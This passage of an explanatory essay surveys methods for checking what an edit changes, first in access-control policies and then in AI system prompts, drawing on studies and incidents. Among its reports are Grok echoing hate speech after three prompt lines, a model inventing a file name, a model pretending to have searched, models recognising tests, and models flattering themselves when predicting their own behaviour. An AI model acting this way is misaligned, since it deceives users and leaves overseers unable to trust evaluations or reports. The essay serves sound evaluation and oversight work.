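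In the remaining 19 cases, the policy passed every check but was still wrong, because AutoCedar had checked it against the wrong target. In 17 of the 19, a floor required access that the reference policy denies. These errors mostly granted too much access, which is more dangerous than granting too little when an agent can send email or move money.

Organisations' own documents may be harder to handle than the 200 requirements, which a language model wrote from structured specifications and which Vatsa and colleagues note are more explicit as a result. AutoCedar correctly decided 268 of 316 requests based on requirements for three existing types of system, compared with 109 for direct generation. Most of the requests that AutoCedar got wrong could not be expressed in its vocabulary. The researchers also asked 14 people to choose between finished policies. The participants usually preferred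 AutoCedar's, but this did not test how well people perform as reviewers.

### Limiting what a mistranslation can change

*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (Wessner, Meuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model a smaller task. Users of a university network write requests as they would to a help desk, such as "I need to do experiments with the robot arm". The model looks up users, devices and services in a directory and returns an "intent", which states who wants access to which service, under what conditions, and whether to permit or deny it. The model does not read or rewrite the existing policy.

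A fixed algorithm makes the edit. Each department keeps one list of what its members may reach and another of who may reach its services, and a request succeeds only if both departments' lists allow it. To grant access, the algorithm adds it to each of the two lists that does not already allow it. To remove access, the algorithm removes the matching requests from the existing entries. The people responsible for the affected lists then approve or reject the change.

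This design limits what an edit can change before anyone compares two versions. An edit can change the outcome only for requests that match the intent, and the changes either all permit requests or all deny them. A misunderstanding about the robot arm could open the wrong service to the user, but it could not also close a service to somebody else. For the email assistant, the intent would be "permit messages to clients", and a reviewer would know that no other messages were affected. The reviewer might still overlook that messages to clients include those with confidential attachments, so reviewers still need a list of what changed.

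Wessner and colleagues tested 17 language models on 450 requests (50 scenarios, each worded nine ways). With a small network, accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9%. The best result rose to 98.7% when a search step first selected the users, devices and services likely to matter. GPT-4.1, the most accurate model in the first test, made no mistakes when a request named everything explicitly, but its accuracy fell to 94.7% when the request only implied what the user needed. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

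One request said a lab technician had written programs on his PC and wanted to deploy them to a server. The correct intent permits access only from that PC. In 60 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 identified the technician and the server but left out the restriction to his PC. The researchers chose this case because at least one model had trouble with it, so 60% is not a typical error rate. The error is still worrying because a rule with a missing condition looks complete but permits too much. Wessner and colleagues rely on human approval to catch such mistakes and have not yet measured how well this works.

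### When a language model judges the effect of an edit

*Sketch-Based Access Control* (Monteiro and Das, 2026) lets people draw the access they want. A user might sketch family members, guests and a front-door camera, with arrows for who may use what. A language model turns the drawing into rules for who may do what, with which resource and when. It also flags risks, ambiguities and conflicts. The user can then edit the rules, change the drawing or write a comment, and the system carries each change over to the other forms. Ordinary code handles simple changes such as a new name, while the language model re-analyses anything that may alter the meaning.

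The model therefore judges what an edit affects, and Monteiro and Das describe the analysis as heuristic, "not formal verification". The model can raise concerns that a comparison of rules cannot, because it draws on general knowledge of what people consider appropriate. It might warn about confidential attachments even if nobody had listed them as a sensitive attribute. But if it raises no warning, the user cannot conclude that the edit is safe. A comparison covers every request that the attributes can describe, so it would be sensible to compute the changed requests first and then ask a model which look suspicious.

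The interface also tests the rules with short stories, such as one about a guest who tries to use the front camera at 11 p.m. The language model identifies the limits of each rule, a fixed algorithm selects cases near those limits, and the model writes them up with the expected decision. One participant had given access to "friends", but after reading a story about a friend of a friend, they restricted access to people they had approved by name. The stories, unlike a solver's example requests, focus on the cases where people are most likely to have been imprecise.

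Fourteen participants used the interface for places they knew, such as their homes and offices, and gave the final rules an average of 4.85 out of 5 for how well they matched their intentions. Participants rated the rules after reading them on a screen, and no policy engine enforced them, so the study does not show that a program would have acted on the rules as participants expected.

### An exact comparison of the wrong rules

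If an amendment is mistranslated, the comparison is still exact, but it compares the wrong rules. Sometimes the result exposes the error. For example, if a model dropped the exception when translating the narrowed email instruction, the comparison would list messages with confidential attachments as newly permitted, and the principal, who had just excluded them, would probably notice.

Other errors don't show up in the output. Suppose the translation counts everyone in the sales database as a client, including people who have only asked for a price. The comparison would still show "client, unconfirmed, no attachment", which is what the principal expects to see. AutoCedar describes a similar mistake in an app for sharing a musician's album. If the vocabulary records "band member" as a role without specifying the band, a member of any band can download the tracks, and no later check can detect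 the misreading. Showing the principal some of the recipients who count as clients would help more here than a list of attributes.

Comparing two versions also misses any error they share, as in the university example. For instance, both might contain a mistranslated instruction that lets one confirmation cover every message sent that day.

Some instructions cannot be written as rules about single requests. Cedar keeps no record of earlier calls, as Mondl and colleagues point out, so a limit of ten client emails a day works only if another program counts the messages and supplies the total. AWS has since added a second language, Dogwood, to limit how often an agent may act and to control the order of its tool calls, according to its *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. An analyst comparing two such policies has to consider sequences of calls, which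 far outnumber single requests. A policy engine also governs only tool calls, not what the assistant tells the user.

### When the labels change and the rules do not

Even when the translation is correct, access can change without any edit to the rules, as it did when data was reclassified in *Subjects, Not Authors*. Of the 90 edits to rules and labels in that experiment, 62 changed authorization.

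Under the narrowed email amendment, if a colleague changes a contract's label from "confidential" to "ordinary", the assistant can send it to a client without asking for confirmation. If someone adds a firm to the client list, the assistant can message everyone at that firm without confirmation.

To include label changes in the comparison, let L and L′ be the labels before and after. If each request r names the actual file and recipient, the requests whose decisions change are those for which P(r, L) ≠ P′(r, L′). This requires a saved copy of the labels for each version, and a new comparison whenever someone changes a label. If the assistant itself has a tool for labelling files, it can relabel a confidential contract with one permitted call and send it to a client with the next, without breaking either rule.

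## AI instructions that stay in ordinary language

Most of what a principal tells an AI system never becomes a rule for a policy engine. "Keep replies short and friendly" contains nothing that a gateway could look up, and it governs what the system writes as well as which tools it calls. Operators usually put such instructions in the system prompt, a text that precedes every conversation, and the language model interprets them again for each answer. A text comparison shows which words an amendment changed. Computing which requests now get a different response would require a defined set of requests, a fixed set of decisions, and a deterministic evaluator with known semantics, none of which a language model provides.

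### Where exact comparison breaks down

The main obstacle is the lack of a reliable way to group requests, rather than their number. Zelkova could compare policies covering infinitely many file names because each policy tests a few attributes and treats all requests with the same values alike. A message to a chatbot has no fixed attributes. It can be any text, after any earlier conversation, and any word might affect the response. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six models on coding tasks and found that hiding one descriptive function name cut the share of correct programs by up to 20 percentage points, regardless of how much of the rest of the prompt the researchers kept. A tester therefore can't assume that one message represents all others that mean the same to a person.

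A simple policy can return only permit, deny or not applicable, but a model returns text. An analyst has to decide which features of the text count as behaviours, such as refusing, giving medical advice or apologising, and any list leaves something out. Test scores are a particularly coarse measure. According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), a prompt may change which supporting facts a model relies on while the quality of its answers stays nearly the same, so comparing scores would show almost no change.

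The language model that evaluates these instructions does not normally give repeatable answers, and its semantics are unknown. It draws each word at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same request can get different answers. An operator can reduce this randomness, but the semantics would still be unknown. The OASIS standard specifies what happens when a permit rule and a deny rule match the same request, while no document specifies what a model does when "be friendly" conflicts with "be brief". In principle the model could be written as a formula, but it contains billions of numbers, and no solver can search it for messages on which two instructions lead to different answers.

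The wording of an instruction also doesn't show how strongly it will act. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It found that instructions about persona and format altered the models' internal processing deeply, while safety instructions barely did, although the models registered both. Deeper internal changes tended to accompany larger effects on behaviour (a correlation of 0.76, where 1 would be perfect). Two added lines that look equally forceful to a reviewer can therefore have very different effects.

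### Running the program under both versions

An analyst who can't reason about an evaluator can still run it. Web servers pose a milder form of the problem, because each has its own configuration language, and translating all of these into formulas would take a great deal of work. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* presents ACtests, small test environments that run the real program under the old and the new configuration. They work as follows:

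1. The test environment reads the live files and database, but anything it writes goes to a separate copy. An isolated network keeps it away from other live services.
2. ACtests builds a list of requests. It either replays the server's access log or combines every user, file and action that the administrator specifies.
3. It sends each request to the program under each configuration and records whether the program allows it.
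4. It keeps the requests with different results and groups them by shared attributes. If a change opens a whole directory, the administrator sees the directory's name and the types of file in it.
5. It marks a changed request as dangerous if the file is hidden (its name begins with a dot), has a suffix such as `.sql`, or has a name containing text such as `phpunit`, which indicates test code. It also marks risky request methods such as TRACE.

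To save time, ACtests removes the work a program does after deciding on access, such as reading a large video file. A crude version of this shortcut also removed some access checks, and it missed about half of the changes on three systems and all of them on Wikipedia. The final version traces allowed and denied requests through the program to find where the last check occurs.

The researchers compared the official configurations of five web applications with 193 versions that users had published. They found 874 changes that allowed access the official version blocked, and classed 168 of them, in 72 of the versions, as vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed 54 and rejected eight, in some cases because the exposed data was already public. Some of the other 706 changes may also be harmful, because the triage rules give no way to determine whether a file that exists on only one system is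 sensitive.

In one case, an administrator added database files and a rule to block names ending in `.sql`. A compressed copy ending in `.sql.gz`, containing the administrators' account details, remained open to the public. Comparing the rules alone would have shown only a new restriction. ACtests found the exposure because it runs the rules together with the files.

The choice of requests determined how much the method could find. The researchers also planted changes in five working systems. Testing every combination of user, file and action revealed all of the changes. Replaying 18 years of Wikipedia's logs revealed 80%, and replaying 1.4 days of logs from a company's web proxy revealed none of 4,861 changes.

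### Adapting the method to a language model

ACtests works without knowledge of the program's semantics, but it requires a list of users, files and actions, a result that is either "allowed" or "denied", and a program that gives the same result each time. A language model meets none of these requirements, so the tester has to choose a sample of requests, run each version on them repeatedly, and use a classifier to sort the answers into behaviours.

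Let p(r) be the probability that an answer to request r shows some behaviour under the old instruction, and p′(r) the probability under the new one. The analysis then produces a difference, p′(r) − p(r), for each request instead of a set of changed requests. This difference may be large for one request and tiny for another.

Suppose a shop adds "Keep replies short and friendly" to its chatbot's instructions. Before the edit, 30% of answers to a certain question mention the deadline for returning goods, and afterwards 10% do. If the tester compares one old answer with one new answer, they will disagree about the deadline 34% of the time:

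0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

Two answers under the old instruction differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). That is more often than an old answer differs from a new one, even though the edit removed two-thirds of the mentions. Counting differences between pairs of answers is therefore a misleading way to measure the edit's effect. The tester should compare how often each version produces the mention, and run the old instruction repeatedly to find out how large a gap can arise by chance.

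A person can classify a few hundred answers by reading them. For thousands, testers usually use another language model as a grader, which makes mistakes. If the grader misses a share m of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true rate p appears as

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

and any difference between the versions shrinks by the factor 1 − m − f. This holds only if the grader makes the same errors on both versions. An instruction to be friendly might lead the model to phrase refusals so gently that the grader overlooks them, and the refusal rate would then seem to fall when only the tone had changed. Repeated runs of the old instruction can't reveal this error. The tester has to check a sample of the grader's verdicts by hand for each version.

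### How many samples a comparison needs

If a tester examines 300 independently chosen requests and finds no change, the edit may still affect others. If it affected 1% of all requests, the chance of missing it all 300 times would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of change is below about 1%. This calculation assumes that a change is visible whenever it occurs, for example because the old version never shows the behaviour in question.

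Detecting a rare change takes far more samples. If a change affects one request in 10,000, about 30,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (solving 1 − 0.9999ⁿ = 0.95 for n, the number of samples). In a service with a million requests a day, that change would affect about 100 of them.

Often a behaviour already occurs under the old instruction, and the question is whether it has become more common. To tell a rate p from a rate q, each version needs about

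n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

samples. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of this size four times in five.

| What the tester wants to detect | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Refusals rise from 10% to 50% | 17 per version |
| Refusals rise from 4% to 6% | 1,860 per version |
| The same rise, with a grader that misses 10% of refusals and wrongly flags 1% of other answers | 2,550 per version |
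| A change that affects 1 request in 10,000 appears at least once | 30,000 |

Using the same requests for both versions can reduce the numbers in the second and third rows, because differences between requests then partly cancel out. Other complications raise them. Thirty answers to each of ten requests test only those ten kinds of request, so they don't count as 300 independent samples of what users ask. A tester who tracks 20 unrelated behaviours, with a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

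For rare behaviours, the grader's errors matter most. If it wrongly flags 1% of answers, a sample of 30,000 produces about 300 false alarms along with the three or so real cases.

### What small edits have done

Some very small edits to a prompt have large effects, and large effects are easy to confirm. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that finds surprising answers and tests edits to the prompt that might explain them. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing a function with parameters called `max` and `min`. These names suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't produce, and Gemma misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30.

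In another case from Karvonen and colleagues, a system prompt told a model to respond with "NO other text", and the model invented a file name for a tool call. Without that line, the model pointed out that the file was missing. A reviewer would expect such a format instruction to affect the length of answers, and might never test whether it affects honesty. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often format instructions have such effects.

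Thirty answers per version are enough to detect these large shifts but not subtle ones. When a behaviour occurs in about half of all answers, chance alone produces a gap of 25 percentage points or more in roughly one comparison in 20. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing a behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They left out the cases in between.

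Other edits change few or none of the model's answers. In an experiment described in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), participants revised a default instruction, and the researchers compared the model's answers to 20 new questions before and after. With an ordinary editing interface, an average of 3.25 answers changed, and four participants' edits changed none. With an interface that helped people build up test cases as they edited, the average was 4.25, but the difference could be due to chance.

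An instruction's measured effect may also depend on its exact wording. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested an instruction that told models to preserve existing code when fixing a bug. To check that the effect was not due to chance, the researchers sampled eight answers for each of 100 tasks. They also tried three other wordings on one model, including a request for the smallest possible patch and a limit of three edited lines. All three reduced unnecessary edits and increased the share of correct repairs. Testing several wordings gives better evidence about the instruction's effect than testing one, but an operator who has already chosen a wording needs to know only what that wording does.

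A more damaging case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task required more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several weeks of internal testing in which no evaluation showed a decline. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit four days after releasing it.

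Weeks of tests can miss such an effect partly because detecting it takes many runs. If the drop was from 70% of tasks solved to 67%, a test with 80% power would need about 3,760 runs per version. But the main lesson is to test more broadly, since the decline appeared in an evaluation that the original tests had not included. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt, and plans to release riskier changes gradually.

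### Three lines in Grok's instructions

In July 2025, a few sentences had a much worse effect on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok praised Hitler and expressed antisemitic views, as PolitiFact reported, and xAI took it offline. In the company's account, which Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI says that it ran "multiple ablations and experiments", meaning that it removed parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered. It identified three "operative lines":

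- One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending people who are politically correct.
- One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its response.
- One told it to reply just like a human, keep the reply engaging, and not repeat what the post already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings a user had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread. Only the line about political correctness looks risky by itself. A reviewer could easily have approved the other two as ordinary style advice.

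A text comparison of the system prompt might not have shown the outdated instructions. In a timeline quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to other code for bringing them back into use at about 11 p.m. on July 7. The update was live for 16 hours. To catch the change, a tester would have had to compare the complete text that reached the model, or the model's answers.

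The choice of test requests would also have mattered. If the lines made Grok echo the thread it was replying to, the tester would have seen little more than a livelier tone in its answers to neutral questions. The test would have needed threads that already contained hateful posts, and a grader that checked whether Grok agreed with them.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete, because the company had also changed Grok's published system prompt within days of the incident. Fortune (2025) quoted a new instruction to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and linked the change to a rightward tilt in Grok's answers. xAI's statement doesn't report how often Grok showed the behaviour with and without each of the three lines, so outsiders can't tell how much those lines contributed or whether they acted together with the published changes.

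Removing lines one at a time fails when either of two lines is enough to cause a behaviour, because the behaviour continues after each removal and both lines appear harmless. Finding such a pair means testing removals two at a time, which takes 4,950 more versions for a 100-line prompt. An operator who has just made one edit has an easier task, because a single comparison with the previous version includes every interaction between the edit and the existing lines.

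### Changes that nobody thought to look for

A grader checks for behaviours that somebody has listed. To find others, a tester can have a language model read the answers from both versions and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways of doing this. The paper compares different models, but the methods need only two sets of answers to the same requests, so they could also be used to compare two versions of an instruction.

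In the simpler method, a language model notes the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar notes, and the model summarises each group as a claim such as "version B uses more tables". The more technical method passes the answers through another model and looks for features inside that model that are active more often for one version's answers. Kempf and colleagues found the methods about equally accurate, but the simpler one usually described behaviour at a more useful level, for example as tables rather than as vertical bars and hyphens.

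They generated the claims from 1,000 real user requests and tested them on 500 others. For each claim, they recorded frequency, the share of answer pairs in which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy, the share of those pairs in which it appears in the predicted version. A claim that one model gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. A single combined score could have rated this claim no higher than one about a trivial habit that appears in every pair and is only slightly more common in one version.

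When the researchers compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both methods detected an undocumented increase in tables. A direct count confirmed the increase, finding tables in 0.7% of the earlier release's answers and 13.9% of the later release's. These summaries of model changes resemble the ones PolicySummarizer produces for access-control policies, but they can't be checked against an exact set of changes because none exists.

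Other researchers had trained a model to assume its user was a woman. Neither method detected this, because the assumption could have shown in the model's responses to only a few of the 1,000 requests, and even then it rarely did. The two figures don't capture this kind of failure because they measure only the claims a method produces.

### Asking the model what will change

Current evidence gives little reason to rely on a model's answer when it is shown both instructions and asked how its behaviour will differ, although asking would take much less work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models, some both with and without extra reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. They asked each model how often it would, for example, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and compared its predictions with its measured behaviour.

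| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
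| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking models about AI systems in general was at least as informative as asking them about themselves. The models knew something about how AI assistants behave, but little about how they themselves differed from others. Their answers about themselves were also flattering, understating harmful behaviour compared with their answers about AI agents in general. An operator who asks a model whether an amendment will make it less honest should therefore expect the answer to understate the risk.

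These experiments concern a model's behaviour in different situations, not before and after an edit. Karvonen and colleagues tested edits directly by showing models a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, then asking whether the behaviour would change. Training on the measured results of earlier edits made the models considerably better at these predictions, including on kinds of prompt not covered in training.

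But the improvement didn't come from the models' access to their own workings. A model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help an outside predictor. A prediction can suggest which behaviours to test, and running the model with the edit then shows whether they change. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can query the model can run this test.

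### Where the requests should come from

Martin and Xie could generate a request that was certain to exercise a particular policy rule, but nobody can derive from an instruction like "keep it engaging" which messages it will affect. The best available substitute is to replay real conversations, as ACtests does with access logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI did this for new models. OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the last answer, and had the new model write another. A grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. An operator could follow the same steps with one model and two versions of an instruction.

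The results are the best evidence for sampling. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A set of deliberately difficult prompts, the more usual kind of test, predicted it correctly in 7. An audit of replayed conversations would also have found, before release, a new fault in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer.

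The forecasts of exact rates were weaker. For the model GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same. The researchers expected the calculator fault in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but it occurred in 35.2. They traced most of the largest errors to the test setup by having GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again, which should have produced the same rates as real use. This applies the comparison of an old version with itself to the test setup. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

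Williams and colleagues also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although other updates during that time may partly explain this. Operators should therefore run the old and new instructions side by side rather than compare this week's answers with last month's. Replaying old conversations also has a limit, because they come from people who were talking to the old version. If the new instruction makes a chatbot friendlier, users may start to confide in it, and the old logs contain few such conversations.

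Organisations without logs have to invent or borrow requests, and a model may recognise invented ones as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own transcripts came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. According to OpenAI, awareness of being tested has already influenced evaluation results. If a model behaves well under both the old and new instructions whenever it recognises a test, the measured difference will be zero however many samples the tester takes. A test could also show a difference that doesn't occur in ordinary use, for example if an amendment that mentions audits improves behaviour only in conversations that look like audits.

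Borrowed conversations are more natural but less representative. When Williams and colleagues replayed a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of OpenAI's recent ones, the average error in the predicted rates rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

Plain sampling is still unlikely to catch rare behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Erik Jones and nine co-authors, 2025) proposes estimating the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour, including probabilities too small for a short test to reveal. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of queries increases, so a modest sample can forecast the worst case across a much larger one. To judge an edit, an operator would make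 this forecast for each version and compare the two.

*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes another shortcut, which estimates the rate of rare harmful behaviour in a small model by mixing its word probabilities with those of a second model. One reader objected that the two models might express the same behaviour in different words. If one tends to insult people with "buffoon" and the other with "numbskull", the method could estimate the rate of insults at one in a million when they are far more common.
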